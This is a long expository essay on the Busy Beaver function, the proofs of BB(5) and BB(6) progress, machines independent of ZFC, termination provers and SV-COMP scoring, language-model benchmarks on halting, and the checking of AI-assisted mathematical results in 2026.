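Tibor Radó set up such a ranking in 1962 with what he called the Busy Beaver game. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. For example, one machine has states A and B and starts in A on a tape of 0s. In A, it writes 1, moves right if it read 0 and left if it read 1, and enters B. In B, it halts if it reads 1, and otherwise writes 1, moves left and enters A. It halts at its sixth step. No two-state machine that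 halts runs longer, so BB(2) = 6.

A program that calculated BB(n) for every n would solve the halting problem. Given any program and input, we could build a Turing machine that writes the input on a blank tape and then runs the program. If the machine had n states, we would calculate BB(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would. An upper bound on BB(n) would work too, so no computable function stays above BB(n) for every n.

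For any one n, however, BB(n) is a single number, and finding it means settling the halting question for finitely many machines. The theorem doesn't determine at which n this becomes too hard. Radó and Shen Lin proved that BB(3) = 21, and in 1963 Radó wrote that for four states "the situation seems to be entirely hopeless at present". In 1983 Allen Brady published a proof that BB(4) = 107. In 1990 he predicted that the conjectured five-state value, 47,176,870, would "never be proved". *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) quotes both remarks above its proof that BB(5) = 47,176,870.

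### How the proof of BB(5) works

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the winning machine in 1989. These are all its rules:

| State | If it reads 0 | If it reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, enter B | write 1, move left, enter C |
| B | write 1, move right, enter C | write 1, move right, enter B |
| C | write 1, move right, enter D | write 0, move left, enter E |
| D | write 1, move left, enter A | write 1, move left, enter D |
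| E | halt | write 0, move left, enter A |

An ordinary computer can run this machine to the end, which shows that BB(5) is at least 47,176,870. The hard part is to show that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts.

A five-state machine has ten rules. Each can be any of 20 instructions (two symbols to write, two directions, five next states) or missing, in which case the machine halts when it reaches that rule. This makes 21^10 machines, or about 16.7 trillion. Blanchard and colleagues reduced the number by starting from a machine with no rules and, each time a machine halted at a missing rule, trying the possible ways of filling it in. A machine that never halts never reaches its missing rules, so analyzing it once covers every way of completing it. They also skipped machines that differ only in the names of their states. This left 181,385,789 machines.

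They then ran the machines through a series of programs they call deciders. A decider takes a machine and, after a finite time, prints "halts", "runs forever" or "unknown". In terms of the earlier trade-off for tools, it is never wrong and accepts every machine, but it doesn't always answer. Machines marked "unknown" went on to the next method.

| Method | Machines it settled |
|---|---|
| Looking for halting or repetition within a step limit | 175,373,810 |
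| Closed sets built from short strings of tape symbols | 6,005,142 |
| Three other closed-set methods | 6,617 |
| Running long-lived machines until they halted | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |
| Converting the machine into one already settled | 24 |

The first method was enough for nearly 97% of the machines. Some of these halt quickly, some return to an earlier configuration, and some repeat the same movements forever as they shift along the blank tape.

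### Enclosing a machine's future

The closed-set methods all use one idea. To prove that a machine never halts, we look for a set of configurations with three properties.

- It contains the starting configuration.
- From any configuration in the set, the machine's next step leads to another configuration in the set.
- No configuration in the set is one where the machine halts.

The machine starts inside the set and can't leave it, so it never halts. The set may also contain configurations that the machine never reaches, which helps because a large set with a simple description is easier to check than the exact set of configurations the machine visits.

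We can sometimes prove that a machine runs forever without understanding the pattern on its tape. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example whose tape looks extremely complicated for at least the first 10,000 steps. The machine can halt only by reading a 0 in state C. It enters C only from state B, by moving left, and it enters B only from state A, by writing a 1 and moving right. So whenever it is in B, the square to its left holds a 1, and whenever it is in C, it is reading that 1. The set of all configurations that obey these two conditions contains the start, no step leads out of it, and the machine doesn't halt anywhere in it, so the machine runs forever.

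Every machine that never halts has at least one such set, namely the configurations it visits. The difficulty is describing such a set in a form a program can check. Because no program decides halting, the deciders will miss some machines that never halt, whatever kind of checkable description they use.

Most of Blanchard and colleagues' deciders describe sets using regular languages, which are the sets of texts that a program with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Regular languages were enough to settle every four-state machine. For 17 of the five-state machines, an intensive search found no regular description, and Blanchard and colleagues strongly suspect that none exists. They settled these machines with a more general kind of description.

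The deciders left thirteen machines unsettled. One of them, Skelet #1, falls into a loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. Another, Skelet #17, needed a formal proof of almost 7,000 lines. Both are named after Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, who claimed that his 2003 program left only 43 five-state machines unsettled. Other researchers could hardly check this claim because the program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code.

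Blanchard and colleagues avoided this problem by having a computer check everything. Tristan Stérin started the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022 as an online project open to anyone, and most of its contributors had no academic post. In spring 2024 a contributor who uses the name mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a proof checker since renamed Rocq. Coq first checks a proof that the deciders are never wrong, then runs the deciders and the enumeration. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions.

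The result no longer depends on Coq alone. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly report on the project's work, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's language model Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean, another proof checker. The translation initially lacked two of the 13 individual proofs but was complete by 25 July.

### BB(6) and the Antihydra

In 2007 the longest-running six-state machine known to halt took a number of steps with nearly 3,000 digits. In June 2025 mxdys found one that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. Here a↑↑b means a tower of powers with b copies of a, so 2↑↑4 = 2^(2^(2^2)) = 65,536. The triple arrow repeats this operation, so 2↑↑↑5 is 2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑2))). Working outward, the innermost bracket is 4, the next is 65,536, and the next is a tower of 65,536 twos. The final number is a tower of that many twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters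 Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* notes that even the tower is too long to write out in the universe.

Nobody can run such a machine step by step. Researchers instead prove rules that each summarise a huge number of steps, and apply those.

A machine that never halts may be a worse obstacle. In June 2024 the project singled out a six-state machine that it named Antihydra. At certain moments its tape holds two rows of 1s separated by a 0. The length of the first row is a counter that starts at 0, and the length of the second is x − 4, where x starts at 8.

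- If x is even, the machine replaces it with 3x/2 and adds 2 to the counter.
- If x is odd, the machine replaces it with (3x − 1)/2 and subtracts 1 from the counter. If the counter is already 0, the machine halts instead.

The first eight values of x are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90 and 135, and the counter goes from 0 to 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 10. The machine halts if and only if, at some point, x has been odd more than twice as often as even.

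If odd and even numbers were as random as fair coin flips, the counter would gain one half per step on average, and it would soon be very unlikely to fall back below zero. Let p be the probability that the counter ever falls one below its present value. With probability one half it falls at the next step. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall three times, so p = 1/2 + p³/2, whose solution below 1 is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To drop below zero from a height h, the counter has to fall h + 1 times, which has probability p^(h+1). The counter has already climbed above a billion in simulations, and Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that Antihydra ever halts at about 4.84 × 10^−224,394,395.

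This isn't a proof, because the rules determine x completely, with no coin flips involved. Similar estimates have failed before. According to Blanchard and colleagues, poor probabilistic models can predict that a machine is certain to halt when mathematicians have proved that it never does. But nobody knows how to prove anything much stronger about Antihydra. Its rules resemble those of the Collatz conjecture, which is also unproven, and in 1972 John Conway showed that no program can settle all questions of a general Collatz-like form.

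Conway's theorem concerns the whole family and doesn't imply that the question of whether Antihydra halts is unprovable either way. *At the Limits of Computability* (dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) calls any connection between such six-state machines and the limits of ZFC speculative. As with Goldbach's conjecture, a proof that "Antihydra never halts" is independent of ZFC would also show that Antihydra never halts.

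The project calls machines like this Cryptids. By the same kind of estimate, most known Cryptids either almost certainly run forever or almost certainly halt, but for one the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of running forever.

Any proof of the value of BB(6) has to settle all of these. Blanchard and colleagues predict, deliberately echoing Radó and Brady, that nobody will ever find one. Their forecast has a better basis because it rests on identified problems that resemble a famous unsolved one, while Radó and Brady were judging the methods of their day. Still, Brady made his prediction after doing what Radó had thought hopeless.

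### The shrinking list, and what AI contributed

The list of undecided six-state machines has shrunk quickly. It started at about 33 billion, after the same kind of pruning as for five states.

| Date | Undecided six-state machines |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1,416 |
| End of June 2026 | 1,094 |
| End of July 2026 | 1,064 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
| 30 September 2026 | 797 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

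The first figure comes from BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025) and the last from BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The 2026 figures count a group of machines as one if it is known that either all of them halt or none do. Without this grouping, the October figure is 1,303.

Language models played a growing part in this. In July, mxdys settled one machine with a model's help. In August, mxdys used a model to produce proofs for 20 machines. When BusyBeaverWiki reported this, Rocq had confirmed two of the proofs and the other 18 were under review. The same model had written 32 other Rocq proofs and found settings for existing deciders that settled ten more machines. For September, BusyBeaverWiki reports a "clear up-tick" in solved machines and lists the increasing use of AI solvers as a large factor. That edition is still a draft and doesn't give the number of machines each method settled. People also solved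 some machines by older means, such as simulating them with shortcuts until they halted.

In August a contributor called carrino used Claude to finish the four-state case of a variant of the problem. This variant concerns how long a machine can run before it enters one of its states for the last time, and the answer for four states is 32,779,478 steps. Once Rocq accepts a proof, the proof is equally reliable whether a person or a model wrote it. Claims without a proof accepted by Rocq deserve more caution.

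AI systems have also improved understanding of the undecided machines, though they have not shortened the list. Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that uses the language model Gemini. The system runs a machine, compresses its tape into blocks of repeated symbols, and has Gemini guess arithmetic rules for how the blocks change. It then tests the guesses against further simulation, drafts a proof and translates it into Lean. For eleven undecided six-state machines with no written analysis, it found and proved exact rules like Antihydra's. Whether these machines halt is still unknown, but it is now a short question about whole numbers. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally class them as Cryptids. The project may not accept all eleven, because it usually reserves that name for machines whose arithmetic question people have reason to think is hard.

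### Machines that search for a contradiction in ZFC

The six-state machines are hard for people, and for AI systems so far. For larger n, we can prove that ZFC doesn't determine BB(n).

A Turing machine with some number of states, k, can list all the proofs in ZFC and halt if it finds a contradiction. Assume ZFC is consistent, so the machine never halts. Suppose ZFC proved that BB(k) = m for some number m. It could also prove, by a long but finite calculation, that this machine is still running after m steps. ZFC would then prove that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZFC is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. So ZFC can't prove the value of BB(k), or of BB(n) for any larger n, since adding unused states to the machine doesn't change what it does.

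The converse also holds, as Harvey Friedman showed in a comment on the announcement of Aaronson's 2020 survey, *The Busy Beaver Frontier*. If ZFC can prove that each non-halting n-state machine never halts, then it can also prove the value of BB(n), because the other machines can be run until they stop.

Each known machine that never halts, but that ZFC cannot prove never halts, gives an upper bound on the smallest k for which ZFC cannot determine BB(k). BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the record-setting machines. Most of its entries are for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but the bounds also hold for ZFC, because ZF proves that a machine never halts whenever ZFC does.

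| Date | States | Found by | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | Depends on a result of Friedman's with no published proof |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear | No formal check; careful written account in 2023 |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel | No formal check; bachelor's thesis |
| August 2024 | 636 | Rohan Ridenour | No formal check |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade | No formal check |
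| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid | No formal check; announced in a chat message |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, using ChatGPT | Rocq, by Ketchersid with Claude |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | Rocq, with GPT and Claude |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq, with Claude |

The 7,910-state machine looks for a counterexample to one of Friedman's finite statements, while the later machines search directly for a contradiction in ZFC. Aaronson, in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, credits Riebel's thesis with the first careful account of O'Rear's 748-state result, seven years after O'Rear announced it.

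Formal verification matters here because a small mistake in the program would leave a machine that searches for something else, and its size would have no bearing on ZFC. Mira had already claimed machines of 387, 314 and 256 states in late September 2026, and said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had helped find them. BusyBeaverWiki's history omits these, and its first entry for Mira is the 254-state machine, which has been checked in Rocq.

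The number of states fell from 7,910 to 215 because people, and recently language models, found ways to write one program more compactly, not because ZFC became weaker. They used better compilers, which turn ordinary code into Turing machines, and trimmed the axioms. Wade's 432-state machine leaves out the axiom of regularity, because ZF is consistent exactly if the remaining axioms are.

The same approach works for other theories. Since PA is weaker than ZFC, it also cannot settle whether the 215-state machine halts. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 372-state machine specifically for PA, though the newer ZFC machines are smaller. Mira has claimed a 238-state machine for PA. House also built a 493-state machine for ZFC with a large-cardinal axiom added.

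The proof of BB(5) can be carried out in ZFC, so if ZFC is consistent, the first n for which it can't prove the value of BB(n) is somewhere from 6 to 215. No better lower bound is known. Aaronson conjectures that this n is at most 20, and that the corresponding number for PA is at most 10. His conjecture is plausible because very small machines already run into hard number theory. One 15-state machine halts only if a conjecture of Paul Erdős is false, namely that every power of 2 above 2^8 has a digit 2 in base 3. A 25-state machine, verified in Lean, halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. But a hard conjecture may still have a proof in ZFC, and showing that ZFC can't prove whether some 20-state machine halts would probably take a much more ingenious idea than further trimming of a program that lists proofs.

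### How far the small machines generalise

As evidence about how common hard questions are, the Busy Beaver project has an advantage over most sources because it has to deal with every machine of a given size, not only those that look approachable. It has settled all of the five-state machines and all but 1,303 of the about 33 billion six-state machines, leaving roughly one in 25 million. The halting problem can therefore be undecidable even if nearly every small case is easy.

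The easy cases, though, are mostly machines that do nothing interesting, such as those that drift along a blank tape forever. Programmers write software for a purpose and usually have reasons to believe it works, but there are no such reasons for a randomly generated machine. The proportion of easy machines is therefore a poor guide to how often tools succeed on real software, which could be more or less often. It is also a poor guide to larger machines, because nobody has tried to settle all the machines with, say, 15 states.

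Where the questions become hard also depends on how we measure size. Machines with three states and three symbols have nine rules, one fewer than five-state machines with two symbols, yet researchers still don't know whether four of the three-state machines halt. They expect one of the four to halt, which would set a new record. Blanchard and colleagues call it lucky that no five-state machine is a Cryptid.

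No single success or failure can test the theorems. The proof of BB(5)'s value is consistent with Turing's result, which concerns infinitely many machines, and a permanent failure at BB(6) wouldn't show that anything is unprovable. A better mathematician than any now working, human or AI, might settle Antihydra and the other unsolved six-state machines with some new idea about numbers. But if ZFC is consistent, no mathematician, however talented, can prove the value of BB(215) from its axioms.

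## Measured results: how software tools and language models handle undecidable problems

Unlike the Busy Beaver researchers, engineers work with programs written to do a job, and they ask specific questions, such as whether a loop in a device driver can freeze the computer. Termination provers try to answer such questions, and we can learn how often they succeed only by testing them.

### How a termination prover works

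We can prove that a loop ends for every starting value by finding a whole-number quantity, called a ranking function, that never drops below 0 and falls by at least 1 in each round. For a loop that subtracts 1 from x as long as x is above 0, x itself is a ranking function. If x starts at 50, the loop runs for at most 50 rounds. Turing recommended this method in a 1949 conference paper, where he suggested that the programmer state the quantity and someone else check it.

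A tool can check a ranking function without running the loop. For the countdown, it has to confirm that if x > 0 and x′ = x − 1, then x′ ≥ 0 and x′ < x. This statement uses only addition and comparison of whole numbers, so it belongs to Presburger's theory, in which a program can settle every question. The tool can also find a ranking function by starting with a general form, such as ax + by + c for a loop with variables x and y, and solving for values of a, b and c that meet the conditions.

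Proving that a loop stops sometimes takes a pair of numbers. Suppose a loop runs while x and y are both above 0, and each round either subtracts 1 from y, or subtracts 1 from x and lets the user enter any whole number for y. We can't say in advance how many rounds there will be, but the loop must stop. If we compare pairs (x, y) as a dictionary compares words, looking at x first, the pair falls in every round, and such pairs can't fall forever. This amounts to giving each pair the ordinal ω·x + y, as in the proof of Goodstein's theorem.

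These methods have not proved that the Collatz loop terminates. The loop halves x if it is even and replaces it with 3x + 1 if it is odd, until x reaches 1. Halving lowers ax + b only if a is positive, but the other step changes ax + b by a(2x + 1), which is a decrease only if a is negative. So no ranking function of this form exists, and nobody has found one of any other form that provably works. Starting from 27, x climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. If the Collatz conjecture is true, the number of steps remaining is a ranking function, but proving that this number is always finite means proving the conjecture.

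To prove that a loop can run forever, a tool looks for a set of states that the program can enter and never leave, much as the Busy Beaver deciders do. For a loop that adds 2 to x as long as x is even, the even numbers are such a set. If the tool can't prove either that the loop stops or that it can run forever before time runs out, it answers "unknown". The user can't tell from this answer whether a little more time would have helped or the tool would have searched forever. Better search methods can make this answer rarer, but a tool that accepts every program and is never wrong can't eliminate it.

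### A competition for provers

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) has compared software verifiers every year since 2012. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected answer (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). A tool has 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory for each task. One of the properties is termination, which a program has only if it stops on every input.

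| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Can run forever", correct, with a confirmed witness | +1 |
| "Can run forever", correct, without a confirmed witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Can run forever", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

A witness is a description of an infinite run that a second program, called a validator, can check. Because wrong answers lose points, answering "terminates" gains points on average only if the answer has more than a 94% chance of being right.

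However, a correct "terminates" answer earns two points without any proof, so a tool can rank highly without proving termination. Beyer and Strejček report that a format for termination proofs is new and that few validators can read it, so in 2026 the organisers tried it out without counting the results. PROTON, a tool from Tata Consultancy Services, won the termination category in both 2025 and 2026. It looks for program states that recur in a loop, and if it finds none, it relies on checks that give high confidence of termination but not a proof.

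The scores also depend heavily on a few programs. The organisers give four groups of termination programs equal weight, whatever their size. In 2025 one group had only 34 programs and another had about 1,800, so one wrong answer of "terminates" in the small group lowered the total score by about 550 points, out of a possible 4,079.

In the SV-COMP (2026) results for termination, PROTON scored 3,368 out of 3,734 points on 2,146 programs. UAutomizer, from the University of Freiburg, came second with 2,616, and AProVE, from Aachen, came third with 2,077. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025 because the organisers changed the set of programs.

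The order can reverse on other software. On 215 termination tasks from Linux device drivers, which count towards a separate category, UAutomizer scored 201 points out of 257 and PROTON scored 37. On 32 programs that use uthash, a library for looking up stored data, PROTON scored 54 out of 64 and UAutomizer scored 0. So a tool's score on one collection of programs is a poor predictor of its score on another.

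### Language models on the same programs

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave language models the 2,328 C programs from the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, about 66% of which terminate. In the prompt, they explained the scoring, asked for a witness whenever the model answered that a program can run forever, and allowed the model to decline to answer. They collected 20 answers from each model for each program and scored them in two ways. The first method used one answer picked at random. The second used ten answers and accepted the verdict only if all ten agreed, counting any disagreement as "unknown".

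| Model or tool | One answer | Ten answers that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE | 2,219 | |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition with ten votes per program, but both fall behind UAutomizer with a single answer. Voting helps by filtering out doubtful answers. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model with public weights, gained more than 2,600 points this way and gave no verdict on 23% of the programs, compared with 3% for GPT-5. The 165-point gap between PROTON and GPT-5 is smaller than the penalty for a single wrong "terminates" in the group of 34, so it is weak evidence of which is better.

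The models were much worse at justifying their verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program can run forever, its witness passed the validator in only 41.4% of cases, compared with 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so its rejected witnesses failed because of their content. Sultan and colleagues used a single validator, whereas the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, so an official entry might have done somewhat better.

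The required format, a graph of program states and the steps between them, may be part of the trouble, so Sultan and colleagues also asked for a plain condition on the inputs that make a program run forever. One example is a loop that runs while y is above 0. If x is negative, each round sets y to −x − 1, and otherwise it subtracts 1 from y. The loop runs forever exactly when y starts above 0 and x is below −1. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right condition in 87% of its attempts and a valid graph in 80%. On 40 others that involve products and squares, it gave the right condition in 77%. Most of its errors came from overlooking a test the program makes before the loop, or from describing only some of the inputs that make the program run forever.

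On short programs, then, the models can usually explain their verdicts. On the full set, a correct verdict with a bad witness may come from a sound idea written down badly or from a guess based on how the code looks, and the score doesn't separate the two. A user who can't check the verdict has to trust the model. One remedy is to have a model propose a proof and an ordinary program check it, as Rocq does for the Busy Beaver project. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026) uses models to generate ranking functions, which suit this approach because they are hard to find and often easy to check.

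An easier test gave similar results. In *CWM*, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) introduced a model of the same name that Meta had trained partly on records of running programs. They tested it on 230 small Python programs, half of which terminate. To claim that a program can run forever, a model had to name an input that would make it do so. The claim counted as correct if the program was known not to terminate and was still running on that input after five seconds. CWM and Qwen3-32B each scored about 94% when they reasoned before answering. When they answered at once, they scored 37% and 49% respectively, no better than always answering "terminates".

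Copet and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because halting is undecidable, but they warn against reading much into the scores. Real software has hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for each non-terminating one. If a model classifies 94% of each kind correctly, and there are 1,000 terminating loops for each non-terminating one, it will raise about 60 false alarms for every non-terminating loop it finds.

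These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones released since would probably score higher. Even a perfect score on a finite list of programs would not contradict Turing's theorem.

### Which programs the tests contain

Every SV-COMP task comes with its expected answer. A program that halts only if an open conjecture is false therefore can't be a scored task until mathematicians settle the conjecture. The benchmark leaves out programs on which all known methods fail, so a high score shows only that a tool does well on questions that people or other tools have already answered.

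The programs also reflect programmers' habits. Programmers usually expect their loops to end and keep them simple enough to see why. About a quarter of the 2,328 programs belong to a family called "product lines", and GPT-5 failed on only 1.3% of those. It failed on 15% of the programs that run several threads at once, which are also harder for people to follow. All the models did worse on longer programs. The programs average about 6,000 tokens (word-like pieces of text), far less than the code of a web browser, and nobody wrote them to defeat a particular tool, as the diagonal proof constructs a program to do.

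The programs and expected answers are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because the models could state input conditions in a format that doesn't appear online, and models that don't reason did far worse. On the smaller Python set, renaming functions and variables made no difference. These findings are reasonable evidence that the models weren't reciting answers, but Sultan and colleagues leave systematic tests on rewritten or newly generated programs for later work.

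### Halting on typical programs

We can avoid selecting programs by considering all programs of a given size, as the Busy Beaver project does, and asking what proportion a method gets right. In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that, for one standard kind of Turing machine, a program can decide halting for a proportion of machines that approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

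The machines have a tape with a left end, where the head starts. If the head tries to move left from there, it falls off and the run breaks off. If a machine's rules are chosen at random, then until it repeats a state, each step uses a new rule, so the head moves left or right as if by a fair coin toss. A machine with many states usually takes many steps before it repeats one, and a head moving at random from the edge will probably have fallen off by then. To decide halting, we run each machine until it falls off, halts or repeats a state, and give no answer in the last case.

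So the program succeeds on almost all machines because almost all of them fall off the end of the tape before they repeat a state. The share that repeats a state first shrinks slowly as the number of states grows. By a rough calculation, it is about 8% for machines with 10,000 states and still nearly 3% for those with a million. Hamkins and Miasnikov note that their proof depends on the machine model, and it fails if the tape is endless in both directions. In 2007 Alexander Rybalov showed that no program can decide halting on any set of these machines whose share of the total approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of states grows.

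In ordinary programming languages, programs whose halting is hard to decide may not become rare as programs get longer. In a 2005 paper, Sven Köhler, Christian Schindelhauer and Martin Ziegler studied a real language with only eight symbols. They proved that there is a fixed proportion ε > 0 such that every program that tries to decide halting is wrong about at least that proportion of programs of length n, for infinitely many n. Roughly, this is because programs that begin with the same short piece of code make up a constant share of all long programs.

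Köhler and colleagues also proved that, for any error rate above zero, some program does at least that well, again for infinitely many lengths. The two results are compatible because they can hold for different lengths. Together with Hamkins and Miasnikov's theorem, they show that the meaning of "most programs" depends on the language and the way of counting. None of these ways of counting resembles how programmers choose which programs to write.

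### Other undecidable problems that engineers meet

By Rice's theorem, checking almost any other property of a program's behaviour is undecidable too. To verify that a banking program never lets a balance go below zero, a tool typically needs an invariant, a condition that holds when a loop starts and that each iteration preserves. Checking a proposed invariant is often routine, but finding one is hard, as with ranking functions.

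Type checking, which catches errors such as adding a number to a name before a program runs, can also be undecidable. In 1994 Joe Wells proved this for System F, a small language that logicians use to study types. In 2017 Radu Grigore showed that Java's rules for generic types can simulate any Turing machine, so no compiler can apply them correctly to every program and always finish. C++ has the same problem with templates, which are patterns that the compiler fills in to produce code. Compilers deal with this by setting a limit. The compiler GCC reports an error after 900 levels of nested templates unless the programmer raises the limit, and few programmers reach it.

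Verification tools pass many of their questions to solvers, programs that look for numbers satisfying a list of conditions. Given enough time, a solver can always settle conditions in Presburger's theory. If the conditions multiply unknowns together, the problem includes Hilbert's tenth problem, and solvers sometimes answer "unknown". One such question is whether x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has a solution in whole numbers, positive or negative. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one in 2019, with numbers of 17 digits, after more than a million hours of computing time. Before then, no known method could have told a user whether to keep searching.

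Integers in most programs have a fixed size, such as 64 bits, which makes these questions decidable but not necessarily easy. For example, whether a given 2,048-bit number is the product of two smaller ones is a finite question, but finding the two numbers would break a common form of encryption.

### Software written together with its proof

A team that writes a program and its proof together doesn't need a tool that works for every program. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that controls access to memory and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof, checked by the proof assistant Isabelle, that its 8,700 lines of C do what a precise specification requires. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it ends. Testing had found 16 faults in the code, and work on the proof found another 144.

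The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of reusable tools and methods. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor by checking the compiled code against the C code. The assumption about hardware remains. The seL4 proofs did not cover Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors published in 2018 that let one program read another's data by timing the processor's operations.

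CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues built and verified with Coq, avoids undecidability in a different way. They proved, roughly, that if the source program has no undefined behaviour (errors for which the C standard prescribes no result), the compiled program behaves as the source allows. If the source runs forever, so does the compiled program. The compiler never has to determine whether a program halts, because the proof is about the translation and covers every program.

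CompCert's original proof assumed that the parser, which reads the source text, and the tools that turn assembly code into machine code were correct. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that testing C compilers with randomly generated programs had exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs. A few were in the unverified parts of CompCert. In about six years of processor time, they found no case in which the verified parts produced wrong code.

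## The record of AI mathematicians so far

Proof assistants such as Rocq and Isabelle check every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so mathematicians can use them on proofs by language models as well as by people. They did so on a large scale in 2026, when AI companies announced solutions to hundreds of open problems. The Indian Express suggested that Gödel's theorems might still limit what AI systems can do. Nobody has traced an AI system's failure on a mathematical problem to incompleteness, though such a failure would be hard to recognise.

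### Results and how well people have checked them

The best-known results of 2026 have had very different amounts of checking.

| Announced | Result | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture (OpenAI) | Nine outside mathematicians verified it |
| 19 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Claude Fable 5) | Reported as announced, but easy to check |
| 8 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI) | Mathematicians think it is correct, but the Lean proof differs from the paper |
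| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems (OpenAI) | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| 26 October | Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | Verified in Lean, according to OpenAI |
| 26 October | Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | Five physicists accepted it on 10 November |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Claude) | Lean and several independent checkers accepted it |

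In 1946 Paul Erdős proposed the unit distance conjecture, that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model disproved the conjecture while the company was evaluating the model. The Indian Express' *When machines do math* reports that the nine mathematicians who verified and wrote up the disproof included the Fields medallist Tim Gowers.

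The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). It says that another polynomial map can reverse such a map if a determinant measuring how the map stretches volume has the same non-zero value everywhere. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions and credited it to Claude. Anyone with algebra software can check such a claim by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place.

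The manuscripts in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* are harder to assess because there are so many. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 in the release, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues call this normal for research at this level.

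Mathematicians have the most confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although nobody has read all of it. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code without a readable version, because Claude's attempts to write one ran to over 250,000 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers had compared its main theorem with the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and run the proof through checkers written in several programming languages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on his university's computers. His 265-page guide for human readers relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

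The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### Why attempts failed

Companies announce successes far more often than failures, so the best evidence about failure comes from a test with a fixed list of problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published one in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the test's 68 conjectures, which Bloom picked from 652 for their interest and difficulty. All 68 were open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must submit a Lean proof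 of the conjecture or of its negation.

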